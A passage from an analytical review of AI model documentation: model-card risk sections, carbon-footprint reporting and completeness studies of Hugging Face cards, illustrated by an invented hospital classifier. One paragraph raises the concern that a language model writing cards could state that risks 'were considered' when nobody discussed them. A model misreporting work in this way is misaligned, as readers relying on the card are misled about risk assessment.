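| How the developers protect the privacy of people in the data | 17 | 0 |
| How they protect the model against attacks | 16 | 0 |
| How they checked the data for bias | 15 | 0 |
| How they involved the people affected | 12 | 0 |
| The quality of data, training and results | 11 | 10 |
| The risks of using the model | 10 | 6 |
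| How a human can override the model | 8 | 0 |
| How people can contest harmful behaviour | 8 | 0 |

Ten cards are a small sample, and even superficial mentions counted. Six cards covered risks, for example, but Puhlfürß and colleagues found little detailed discussion in them. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to developers, because the guidelines describe whole AI systems. For example, only the hospital that installs a classifier can decide how a radiologist overrides it. Part of the gap comes from the format itself, since even a fully completed 2018 model card would cover only 20 of the 43 requirements.

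### Can readers rely on what developers write?

Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers see cards only as "marketing tools". They infer this from the cards, which cover capabilities at length and risks superficially, and did not interview any developers. The motive is plausible, since a frank list of weaknesses may send users to a competitor. But an outside author would still have to ask Hospital A which patients it left out of its data, because only A knows. Some developers also publish unflattering facts. Gao and colleagues quote the card of an image generator, DeepFloyd IF, which states that its training data contain "adult, violent and sexual content". Such an admission is more credible than a reassurance, because the developer has little to gain from inventing it.

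Copying is a bigger problem. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 cards from Hugging Face and found sections related to risk in only 14%. Of those sections, 96% were exact duplicates of another card's. Some duplication is reasonable, because many people upload compressed or repackaged copies of a model, and these probably share most of its weaknesses. Duplication is much less reasonable for a model fine-tuned for a new purpose. If Hospital A copied the public image model's risk section, Hospital B would read about risks related to photographs but none related to pneumonia.

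Cards for popular models cover these topics more often. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 popular cards, and a keyword check found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. But a keyword check can't show whether the text is specific to the model. In Gao's sample, 21 Hugging Face cards had the site template's ethics heading with a placeholder such as "More information needed" under it.

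Using language models to write model cards could make empty text harder to recognise. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) instructs a language model to give the likelihood and severity of each risk, the groups affected and the steps taken to reduce it. If risks are unknown, the model should "note that they were considered". Mitchell and colleagues gave similar advice to human authors, who would know whether they had considered the risks. A language model following this instruction could write that risks were considered when nobody had discussed them.

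Another objection is that these statements have no legal force unless something else, such as the licence, provides it. A sentence in a card does not stop B from using the classifier on children. Defenders reply that a stated purpose helps other people recognise misuse and work out who is responsible. Mitchell and colleagues had a similar aim when they included the people affected by a model among a card's readers. Suppose B sends patients home on the classifier's all-clear alone, and one of them becomes seriously ill. The patient can use the usable entry above to show that B ignored A's written advice, whereas the vague entry would let B claim that it used the classifier as A intended.

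So the reply works only if the wording is specific. Gao and colleagues quote the card of a model that guesses personality from text. The card rules out using the model for decisions about individuals in "employment, education, or legal matters", and a job applicant could cite that sentence. The card of the language model Falcon-180B rules out production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". This wording mainly protects the developers, because after any accident they could say that the user's assessment had been inadequate. About 11% of the documents in Gao's sample contain a disclaimer of responsibility.

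People harmed by a model also need to know whom to contact, but only one of the ten cards in *Model Cards Revisited* gave direct contact details for its developers. The reply is therefore a good argument for writing specific entries, but it does little to defend existing cards.

### What readers do with these sections

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews with 20 analysts who had no degree-level training in machine learning. The analysts first saw the standard card of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not say correctly what the model did, and a reader who doesn't understand the task can hardly judge whether a use is in scope. The analysts then tried an interactive version with plainer language, warnings and results for groups such as race and gender. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand. It prompted some to think about ethics,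 but one said it offered "some considerations" and did not help with the consequences.

Rao and colleagues asked 16 developers what they wanted from a risk section and redesigned it over five rounds of interviews. The developers asked for concrete uses, such as a journalist summarising news, instead of general ones like "text generation". They also wanted the most serious risks marked and a remedy for each one.

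The team then tested the new format on 115 developers, designers and media professionals. Each participant chose between two models based on short descriptions. Next, they read about a real incident, such as a transcription model that invented violent language during pauses in speech, and read risk sections for both models. They could then change their choice. After reading the ordinary cards' risk sections, 76% of developers and 62% of designers changed their minds. With the new format, 82% of developers and 70% of designers did.

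These high figures may be weak evidence that the risk sections had an effect. Rao and colleagues deliberately picked models of similar quality, which makes it easy to switch, and every participant read about the incident. No group read only about the incident, so it is unclear how much the risk sections contributed. There is better evidence that the format matters. Three raters scored developers' and designers' explanations of their choices significantly higher after they read the new version. Media professionals also improved, but that difference could be due to chance.

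### Why ethics resists structured fields

Hospital A can record its licence with one identifier from a public list, but there are several competing lists of harms. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that the guidelines' categories sometimes overlapped or contradicted each other, so they had to devise new ones. Even common words such as "bias" are ambiguous. It is also a technical term in statistics, which caused false hits in Gao's search. One analyst in the interviews took "bias" in a card to mean a technical fault in training that had "nothing to do with" discrimination.

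A shared list would not settle which risks apply, because that depends on where people use the model. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) argue in *LITMUS* that two equally well-informed experts can disagree about whether a risk applies to a use, because they have to decide which harms to consider as well as what the evidence shows. When three experts checked 50 of the judgements made by the team's software, pairs of experts agreed 72% of the time on average.

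The invented classifier shows how far a structured entry could go:

| Part of the entry | Value | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Delayed treatment | Hospital A, from an agreed list |
| Use | Ordering a radiologist's queue | Hospital A |
| People affected | Men over 60, women under 60 | Hospital A, from its test results |
| Likelihood | Misses 15 in 100 pneumonias in these groups | Hospital A, though the rate may differ at B |
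| Severity | Depends on how long a patient with a low score waits | Hospital B |
| Mitigation | A maximum wait for every image | A can recommend it, but B has to carry it out |

A low score does little harm if B's radiologists clear the queue within an hour, but it could be dangerous if nobody looks at low-scoring images until the next morning. So A cannot enter a severity for a hospital whose routine it doesn't know.

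### Attempts to code the risks

Several projects have split the free text into parts. Bridge2AI's *model card schema* has a separate field for the strategy that addresses a risk, and MLDCAT-AP, the European Commission's profile, has a class for risks. Both improve on FAIR4ML's `modelRisks`, which puts a risk and its remedy in the same text.

RiskRAG has the most detailed format. It describes every risk in a phrase that begins with a verb, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions". Each risk has one code for the type of harm and another for whether the harm comes from the model's abilities, the way people interact with it, or its effects on society. RiskRAG also links each risk to examples of use and possible remedies.

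RiskRAG ranks a risk higher if it affects more of the example uses or has already caused harm in a recorded incident. Software can count both, but neither measures severity. A fault that could kill patients in one use would rank below a nuisance that affects four uses, unless the fault had already caused a recorded incident. Rao and colleagues call the ranking a simple first method.

LITMUS starts from the use instead of the model. Its software takes a description of a use and a risk from a list of 24 categories, searches the web for evidence that the risk does or does not apply, and records its verdict and sources on a "risk card". Tirupathi and colleagues tested it on 200 cases based on real incidents and on 120 pairs of uses and risks, written by ChatGPT, in which the risk did not apply. It classified 88% correctly when the claim it was checking read "this is a risk" and 89% when the claim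 read "this is not a risk". The 120 pairs were probably easy to classify, because ChatGPT had been told to make the scenarios unrelated to the risk.

LITMUS made a mistake in a case about Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price forecasts. The software found research papers about accurate forecasting models and concluded that poor performance was not a risk. It also gives the same verdict when it finds no evidence as when it finds evidence against a risk, so it could miss a new kind of harm.

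The risk card has no field for severity, and Tirupathi and colleagues deliberately leave the final judgement to people. A schema for models could also leave severity to the people using the model. For example, hospital A would record the type of harm, the groups affected and the error rates, and hospital B would add the severity for its own patients before using the classifier.

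## How the carbon footprint is recorded

Developers can calculate a model's carbon footprint themselves, unlike the severity of a risk. Training uses electricity, and generating it usually releases greenhouse gases. Developers report the footprint in CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent), the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as the gases released.

### The calculation

The calculation has two steps:

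energy = device power × hours × data-centre overhead

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

The overhead accounts for the electricity that a data centre uses for cooling and other purposes besides running its computers. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 1.2 to 1.7 times the computers' own consumption. Carbon intensity is the amount of CO2e released per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. It is high where power stations burn coal and low where they use wind, water or nuclear power.

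Suppose the invented Hospital A fine-tuned its classifier on four graphics processors (GPUs) of 300 watts each, for 40 hours:

- 4 × 0.3 kW × 40 hours = 48 kWh for the GPUs
- 48 kWh × 1.2 = 57.6 kWh with overhead
- 57.6 kWh × 0.4 kg per kWh = 23 kg CO2e

On a cleaner grid, at 0.05 kg per kWh, the same training would have emitted 2.9 kg.

Suppose that another invented hospital, C, reports 10 kg for a similar classifier. If C is on the cleaner grid, it used 200 kWh, about three and a half times as much as A, even though it reports lower emissions. Using C's training method on A's grid would emit 80 kg. Readers can't work this out from the emissions alone, so a record also needs the energy used and the location.

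It needs the method too, because A could defend several different figures for the same 40 hours:

| How Hospital A (invented) calculates | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power, overhead of 1.2, local grid | 57.6 kWh | 23 kg |
| The same, without overhead | 48 kWh | 19 kg |
| The same, with an overhead of 1.7 | 81.6 kWh | 33 kg |
| Measured power of 210 W per GPU, overhead of 1.2 | 40.3 kWh | 16 kg |
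| Rated power and overhead of 1.2, after buying renewable electricity to match | 57.6 kWh | 0 kg |

The last row uses "market-based" accounting, which counts emissions from the electricity a company has paid for, while "location-based" accounting counts emissions from the electricity the local grid supplied. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes a model card in which Meta reports both for one training effort: 1,999 tonnes by location and 0 tonnes by market. A record that gives only one of these numbers needs to name the method.

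Most developers use a tool to calculate the footprint. CodeCarbon logs the hardware's power draw while the model trains, and the ML CO2 Calculator estimates emissions afterwards from details the developer enters. Wang and colleagues criticise such tools for covering too little of the system, not supporting all hardware and using average carbon intensities. An average can overstate the emissions of a model trained on a windy weekend, when the grid was cleaner than usual.

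### Which fields exist

| | Emissions | Energy | Location | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR4ML 0.0.1 | `hasCO2eEmissions`, as text | None | None | None |
| Hugging Face's header | `emissions`, as a number in grams | None | `geographical_location` | `source` |
| MLDCAT-AP | "carbon emitted" | "power consumption" | None | "measurement methodology" |

The FAIR4ML property is free text, and its definition is ambiguous. Castro and colleagues define it as the emissions "produced by the model", which could mean training, use or both. Hospital A can write "23 kg CO2e, fine-tuning only, 57.6 kWh, overhead 1.2" in the field, and a person at B would understand it, but a program would have to parse the text.

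Hugging Face's *Displaying carbon emissions for your model* describes a more structured entry. Hospital A could fill it in like this:

```
co2_eq_emissions:
  emissions: 23040
  source: "Calculated from rated power, overhead 1.2"
  training_type: "fine-tuning"
  geographical_location: "(city and country)"
  hardware_used: "4 GPUs, 300 W each"
```

The fixed unit makes sorting possible, but it can also cause errors. If A's staff enter 23 because they measured in kilograms, the record understates the emissions a thousandfold. The documentation also includes a suggested calculation based on GPU power alone, with a warning that it leaves out the data centre's heating and cooling. Two developers who follow the same instructions can therefore report figures that differ by this entire overhead, and readers can't tell unless the developers mention it under `source`.

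The carbon footprint entry has no field for energy or training time. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding both, and argued that energy is the better measure of efficiency because it doesn't depend on the grid. Without an energy figure, a reader has to estimate it by dividing the reported emissions by the carbon intensity of the developer's grid, which works only if the developer used the same intensity to calculate the emissions.

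SEMIC's *MLDCAT-AP* (2026), the current version of the European Commission's profile, has an Environmental Impact class with separate entries for carbon, power and method. All three are optional, and none has a field for the unit. "Power consumption" could mean either the rate of energy use or the total, so an author could enter 1.2 kW or 57.6 kWh for Hospital A's GPUs.

A bigger problem is that MLDCAT-AP lists no property that links a Machine Learning Model, in either direction, to a Run, which is where the profile records environmental impact. A Run is one execution of a training or evaluation procedure. It has one property for the impact of training and another for the impact of inference, meaning the use of the finished model. Recording impact by run is sensible, since A may train the same design several times and each attempt uses its own electricity. But without the link, a program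 that starts from the record of A's classifier cannot get to its emissions directly. It could look for a run that used the same training data, but if A trained two models on those X-rays, it might pick the wrong one. A's staff could add their own link, but other catalogues would not be set up to look for it.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable inventory of a model's parts, can also hold energy data. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found an entry for energy consumption in only 19 of 97,940 automatically generated AIBOMs, and none of those entries included a quantity or a unit.

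### Choosing a model by its energy use

When energy and carbon figures are available, MRM3, the schema by Čop and colleagues, records them in a form that software can use. It records the figures for training and inference separately, links each to the device that did the work, and prescribes the unit for every measurement.

The team wrote a query that lists its 22 wireless-location models by energy per inference. These five came first:

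| Energy per inference (millijoules) | Operations per inference | Type of model and its training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 249 | Random forest, UMU |
| 132 | 263 | Random forest, Lumos5G |
| 284 | 140 | XGBoost, LOG-a-TEC (winter) |
| 326 | 134 | Nearest neighbours, UMU |
| 370 | 246 | Random forest, LOG-a-TEC (spring) |

The two UMU models were trained on the same data. The random forest uses less than a quarter of the energy of the other model, even though it performs nearly twice as many arithmetic operations. Choosing between them by operation count would therefore have led to the model that uses more energy.

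All 22 models ran on one device, which makes the ranking fair but limits it to that device. The ranking also leaves out accuracy. Čop and colleagues intend users to set a minimum accuracy first and then minimise energy. A million inferences with the best model use only 0.02 kWh. That amount matters for a small battery-powered sensor, the kind of equipment the schema is meant for, but hardly at all for a hospital.

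### How often developers disclose emissions

These fields are usually empty. Castaño and colleagues collected 170,464 models from Hugging Face in March 2023 and found emissions reported for 1,417 of them, or 0.8%. Over 90% of those came from AutoTrain, a Hugging Face service that trains a model for the user and fills in the figure automatically, so many of these users may never have thought about emissions. Only about 75 models had both a figure and some context, such as the hardware or the location.

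Wang and colleagues repeated the count in August 2025. By then 2,422 of 2,099,013 repositories had the emissions entry, so the number had grown but the share had fallen to 0.1%. Part of the fall is harmless, because many repositories hold compressed or re-uploaded copies that nobody trained anew. The team therefore also examined 5,227 distinct models with more than 5,000 downloads each, and searched papers and project pages as well as the model cards:

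| What the developers disclosed | Share of the 5,227 popular models |
|---|---|
| Type of GPU | 18.3% |
| Number of devices | 7.9% |
| Training emissions | 5.6% |
| Training time | 3.4% |
| Region | 1.0% |
| Electricity use | 0.3% |

Reporting is better for popular models, but emissions figures appear about twenty times as often as figures for the electricity used. Most of the published figures therefore cannot be compared.

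Some of the reported figures are also wrong. Of 338 models with an emissions figure, Wang and colleagues discarded 46 after checking them by hand. The reported figure for training one text filter was 0.04 grams, which a single GPU emits in about one second. At the other extreme, the figure for a model with 7 billion parameters was 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the estimate for GPT-3, which is 25 times larger. The model's page no longer includes that figure.

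Carbon disclosure has become less common for the best-known models. *Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023) surveyed the emissions of 95 models and proposed a central register for such data. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. It distinguished direct disclosure of energy use or emissions from indirect disclosure, where outsiders could make an estimate from the published weights or computing data. No developer disclosed anything directly before 2019. The share of models with direct disclosure peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell as companies began to treat their models as commercial products. In the first quarter of 2025, most notable models had neither direct nor indirect disclosure.

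Usage is even more concentrated on models with no environmental disclosure. In May 2025, 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many language models, went to such models, and 2% went to models with direct disclosure. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers, so its traffic may not match the public's. But the Foundation Model Transparency Index also found disclosure to be rare among the big American technology companies, with environmental information only from Meta.

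### Estimates by outsiders

When developers don't publish the training hours, outsiders can estimate them from the total amount of computation. For a language model, Wang and colleagues multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data, then divide by the speed of the GPUs to get the training time. They add an allowance for restarts and delays, then apply power, overhead and carbon intensity as above. If they can't find or infer the region, they use a world average of 0.445 kg per kWh. For Hospital A's classifier, that average would give 26 kg, which is close to the actual figure on A's grid but nine times too high on the cleaner one.

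With the most extreme errors excluded, about 74% of the method's estimates were within a factor of two of the emissions published by the models' developers, and 82% were within a factor of three. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the estimate was 327 tonnes and the published figure was 291. For the Llama 3 model of the same size, the estimate was 1,010 tonnes and the published figure was 1,900.

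The published figures are also estimates, many of them based on rated power and a national average for the grid, so the comparison partly measures how well two estimates agree. Errors of this size are tolerable in a total, such as Wang and colleagues' estimate of about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000, for training all 5,227 models. But they are too large to show which of two similar models took less energy to train.

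### What the figure covers

Even if the 23 kg figure were measured perfectly, it would cover only the training run that produced A's published classifier. It would leave out at least four other things.

One omission is the training of versions that were discarded. If A trained 20 versions to find the best one, as in the earlier example, and each took equally long, the project emitted about 460 kg. Wang and colleagues also leave out such experiments, because developers rarely record them.

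Another is the base model. Suppose A had started from sam-vit-base, a public image model whose developers report 2.8 tonnes, about 120 times A's own figure. Wang and colleagues estimate that fine-tuned models account for only about 4,000 of the 60,000 tonnes, even though fine-tuning emits more per unit of calculation. However, A shouldn't add the 2.8 tonnes to its own total, because if a thousand hospitals did that, the base model's emissions would be counted a thousand times. It is better for each record to cover only its own model's training and link to the base model through `fineTunedFrom`, so that a program can add up the emissions along the chain and count each model once. This works only if the base model's record includes an emissions figure.

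*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites an estimate that inference, the use of a model after training, accounts for 60% of AI's energy consumption. For a single model, the share depends on how many people use it. Suppose that reading one X-ray keeps a 300-watt GPU busy for one second and uses 0.1 watt-hours, including overhead. A hospital that reads 100,000 X-rays a year would then take nearly six years to use as much electricity as the training did, while a hundred such hospitals would take three weeks.

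Hospital A can't know how many hospitals will use its classifier or what grids they are on. But it can measure the energy used per image on a named device, and B can multiply that by its own image count and its grid's carbon intensity. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) suggests much the same for companies that sell access to language models. The items it lists for them to report include the energy per 1,000 tokens, the region of the data centre, the period of measurement and the version of the method. Training emissions go on a separate line, divided over the expected use, which has to be forecast. A's 23 kg come to 0.023 grams per image if hospitals eventually read a million X-rays with the classifier, and 0.23 grams if they read 100,000.

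The last omission is the emissions from manufacturing the hardware. To include them, A would have to know how much was emitted in making its GPUs and what share of their working life the 160 GPU-hours used. Few hospitals could find out the manufacturing emissions or do more than guess at the share.

Each of these boundaries is valid, but mixing them up causes confusion. Luccioni and colleagues trace the well-known claim that training an AI model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes to a 2019 study by Strubell and colleagues. That study estimated 284 tonnes for an automated search through many possible model designs and under 12 kg for one ordinary training run. Newspapers quoted the larger number as the emissions from training a model, and Luccioni and colleagues still found the claim in 9 of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use in 2025. The number is now too low for the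 largest models, since Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family. Luccioni and colleagues think that exaggerated figures make companies even less willing to publish their own, although accurate figures would be the obvious correction.

### What EU law asks for

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes energy use, though many open models are exempt. Providers without a measurement can give an estimate. Annex XIII also lists energy use among the criteria for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, because the electricity used in training roughly indicates a model's scale.

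SEMIC cites the legal basis for each of its fields. For training energy, it cites both annexes and the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. For inference energy and the measurement method, it cites only the Code. The legal basis is therefore strongest for training energy, which matters less than inference energy when a model is heavily used.

This duty, like the duty to summarise training content, does not cover Hospital A's classifier. It is also of little use to Hospital B, because the documentation is not public and the public summary does not require information about energy.

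## How complete published documentation is, and whether it can be generated

Emissions are the part of a record that authors most often leave blank, but they leave many other parts blank too. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an early large count, reports that Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models on 1 October 2022, of which 32,111 (43%) had a model card. Those 32,111 models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

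The team searched the cards' headings and text for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword shows only that the author mentioned the topic. When the team sorted the sentences in each section by theme, only 27% of the evaluation sections contained results. The true share is probably higher, because the software had already removed all tables, and authors often put their scores in tables. The results the team found were mostly averages over a whole test set, which would hide a gap like the one between older and younger men at the invented Hospital A.

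The gap between sections was also widening. After adjusting for model type, the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by about 0.3. These figures are now four years old, and the site has grown to nearly 3 million models.

### Scoring 97,940 inventories

In July 2026 Erfan and colleagues published a much larger measurement. They ran a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool reads a model's page and files, generates an inventory called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), and grades the inventory out of 100. The mean grade was 54.31.

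The tool sorts the fields into five categories and calculates:

category score = fields present / fields in the category × weight

final score = sum of the category scores × penalty

| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
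| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |
| Sum | 100 | | 57.0 |

The penalty is 10% of the score for two or three missing "critical" fields, 20% for four or more, and a further 5% for five or more missing "important" fields. Most files seem to have lost just the 5%, since 57.0 × 0.95 is 54.2, which is close to the published mean.

The lowest grade in the study was 46.6, so a grade of 54 does not mean that a model's documentation is half complete. Every model gets the full 20 points for required fields, because the tool fills them in. These fields include the name of the file format, its version and a serial number, which all describe the inventory itself. A file with the lowest observed value in every category would get 49.1 points before the penalty and 46.6 after it, exactly matching the lowest grade. If Hospital A uploaded its classifier without any explanation, the classifier would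 probably get about 47. The highest grade was 68.7, which 269 models shared. Many of those were repackaged copies of well-known language models.

The individual fields are more informative than the grade:

| Field | Files that contain it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 97,940 (rounded) | 99.99% |
| Description with real content | 211 | 0.22% |
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
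| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13,228 | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| Energy consumption | 19 | 0.02% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, metrics | 0 | 0% |

The first two rows show that a field can be present without being informative, since almost every description was a placeholder. The zeros in the last row understate what the cards contain. The card of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, which *Learning From the Best* uses as an example, has sections on intended use, misuse and bias, and that model has far more than 100 downloads. A zero for all 97,940 models must therefore come largely from the tool, which did not copy such passages into the matching fields. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

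So the figures measure what one program could extract from the documentation, which is less than a person could learn by reading it. They are still useful because Hospital B's search program would have the same limits as the tool, and would fail to find the intended use of any model.

There are also large differences between types of model that the averages don't show. Text generators make up 84% of the sample. Among the study's 1,082 image classifiers, the type closest to Hospital A's, 93% have a documented licence, 84% a documented dataset and 20% documented technical limitations, based on adding up the study's figures.

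### Reading cards by hand

People can recognise a fact wherever it appears, but they can read far fewer cards than software can. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the cards of 500 sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked each card against 39 elements of Hugging Face's template, making about 78,000 judgements. They rated each element as full, partial or missing, and the majority rating was final. "Partial" included facts that were in the wrong section or only in a linked paper.

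| Element | Cards with no information |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope use | 99% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Direct use | 85% |
| Training procedure | 85% |
| Training data | 68% |
| Hyperparameters | 59% |

Some omissions made the models hard to use. In 23% of cases, the classifier returned numbered labels and the annotators could not establish which sentiment each number meant. If Hospital A made the same omission, Hospital B would not know whether a 1 meant pneumonia or a healthy lung.

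The models' published scores carry over poorly to other data. Most authors had not named their test data, so Kadasi and colleagues ran the models on three public datasets and compared the results with the reported scores, which often came from different data. On 1,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit, the models' average F1 score was 0.41, against a reported average of 0.74. Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of authors overstated their models' performance, but the evidence doesn't support that wording, because a model can score lower on unfamiliar texts even if its author reported an honest result.

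*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated each of eleven topics in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, about 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how a person can understand the model's outputs. Many of the passages on safety and bias were superficial.

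The team also counted 947 different section names in the 100 cards. Information about use appeared under 97 different names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight.

Good cards have gaps too. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), selected 48 cards from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, each with at least 1,000 words and from a different organisation. They used a language model to sort the contents into the sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, then corrected the result by hand. Forty-four of the 48 cards had nothing under intersectional results, and 45 gave no decision threshold. Those are two of the things B would need to interpret Hospital A's 90% sensitivity.

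### Why the figures disagree

Depending on the study, the share of cards with test results is anywhere from zero to over 90%:

| What the documentation covers | All 32,111 cards, 2022 | 97,940 AIBOMs, 2026 | 500 sentiment cards | 100 varied cards | 48 long cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 74% (anything on training) | 39% | 32% | – | 94% |
| Test results | 15% (anything on evaluation) | 0% | 26% (anything on evaluation) | over 90% (metrics) | 71% |
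| Limitations or bias | 17% | 17% | 4% | about 60% (bias) | 94% (caveats) |
| Out-of-scope uses | – | no field | 1% | about 60% | 60% |

Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. The 48 long cards are close to the best on the site, while the sentiment classifiers' cards are at the low end. Kadasi and colleagues chose the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 classifiers, but the top 100 had over 99.99% of the downloads, so hardly anyone uses the other 400. A figure weighted by downloads would be more relevant to users, although the unweighted figure is right for a search program that has to look through everything.

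The studies also count different things, so they can reach different results for the same card and each be correct by its own rules. Suppose Hospital A's card says "do not use this on children" in its opening paragraph and nothing else about limits. A keyword search for "limitation" would miss the sentence. Kadasi's annotators would mark out-of-scope use as partial, because the sentence is in the wrong place, and Mamirov's team would probably rate it as mentioned. The AIBOM tool would have no field for it.

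Scores that combine many fields also depend on how the fields are weighted. Mamirov and colleagues built a program that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models vote on how complete it is. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. Yet the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin gave Anthropic and Microsoft poor grades for their summaries of training data. The results are compatible because Mamirov and colleagues assign 45 of 100 points to dangerous capabilities and safety tests, which fill the long system cards, and only 7 to the training dataset.

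Weights like these make little sense for a small model. More than 30 of the 100 points are for subjects such as biological weapons, jailbreaks and deception, so even a perfect card for Hospital A's classifier would lose about a third of the points. The same problem may inflate the gaps the team reports. Deception tests are worth 4 points per model, or 200 for all 50 models, and the models' cards lost 148 of them. But the 50 include vision models, some of which may be incapable of deception.

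### Do better cards bring more downloads?

Popular models tend to have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* compares the 10% most downloaded of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%, using data from February 2026. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other, but the two groups overlap a lot. The paper's effect size implies that a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen model from the other group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

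The sample is also selective because the researchers excluded models with fewer than two likes, which cut the number from 967,002 to 66,909. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the excluded models, which were the large majority.

Kadasi and colleagues found a stronger link between complete documentation and downloads, with a rank correlation of 0.62 across their 500 classifiers (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones). The correlation between complete documentation and model performance was much weaker, between 0.15 and 0.23 wherever it was statistically significant, so users could infer little about a model's quality from how thorough its card was.

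None of this shows that writing a better card attracts users, and both teams say that their findings are not causal. Popularity could instead lead to better cards, since a developer whose model becomes popular has a reason to improve its card. A common cause could also explain both. For example, a large company has staff to write documentation and a name that brings downloads anyway.

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment, which is better evidence. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the week after. They compared how downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after with the change for 92 similar models that got no new card. Subtracting the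 second group's change removes the effect of anything that affected all models alike.

| | Change in weekly downloads, new card | Change, no new card |
|---|---|---|
| First batch (26 models) | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second batch (16 models) | +29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The larger batch showed no effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have depressed its downloads. I don't find this convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. With only 16 models in the second batch, chance increases in a few could account for much of the rise. The experiment doesn't settle whether cards increase downloads, and it didn't test whether people who read the cards chose or used models better.

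### Why authors leave fields empty

The obvious explanation for missing information is effort, but most of that effort goes into producing the facts rather than writing them down. The 42 cards in the experiment took about 40 minutes each, although their author had not built the models, and that is little time compared with the work of training a model. To fill in the section on results by group, Hospital A has to collect the age and sex of 2,000 test patients and run the comparison. To report an external validation, it needs a second hospital.

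The pattern of filled fields fits this. Training software can write its own settings into a card, which may partly explain why sections on training are so common. Liang and colleagues found that automatic tools had written about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact. Such tools have no information about what the model is for or whom it might harm.

**Missing knowledge** is a different problem because more time would not solve it. Someone who compresses another developer's model and uploads the copy may know nothing about the training data. Hospital A is in a similar position with the public image model its classifier is built on. In large companies, the knowledge may exist but be scattered. Mamirov and colleagues describe engineers who concentrate on performance, safety staff who assess risks, and communications staff who write for the public, but nobody who brings the three together.

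Legal exposure could also discourage authors. Naming a dataset may invite a copyright claim, and a frank list of weaknesses could become evidence after an accident. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. The nearest thing to evidence is how often limitations sections contain a disclaimer, such as a warning that a model is not a diagnostic tool. In the 100 most downloaded cards, 89% of these sections had one, compared with 12% among all cards. Developers with many users seem to think about liability, but in this case it led them to write more.

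**Lack of enforcement** allows the other causes of incomplete documentation to persist. Journal reviewers can require a paragraph on limitations before they accept a paper, but nobody reviews a model card before it goes online. Mamirov and colleagues add that developers face several competing formats and that outsiders have had no practical way to compare the resulting documentation. The team based these arguments on how the industry works and did not survey developers. A rule alone might not achieve much. If Hugging Face refused uploads with an empty limitations field, many developers would probably enter only "may contain biases".

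### Generating cards with language models

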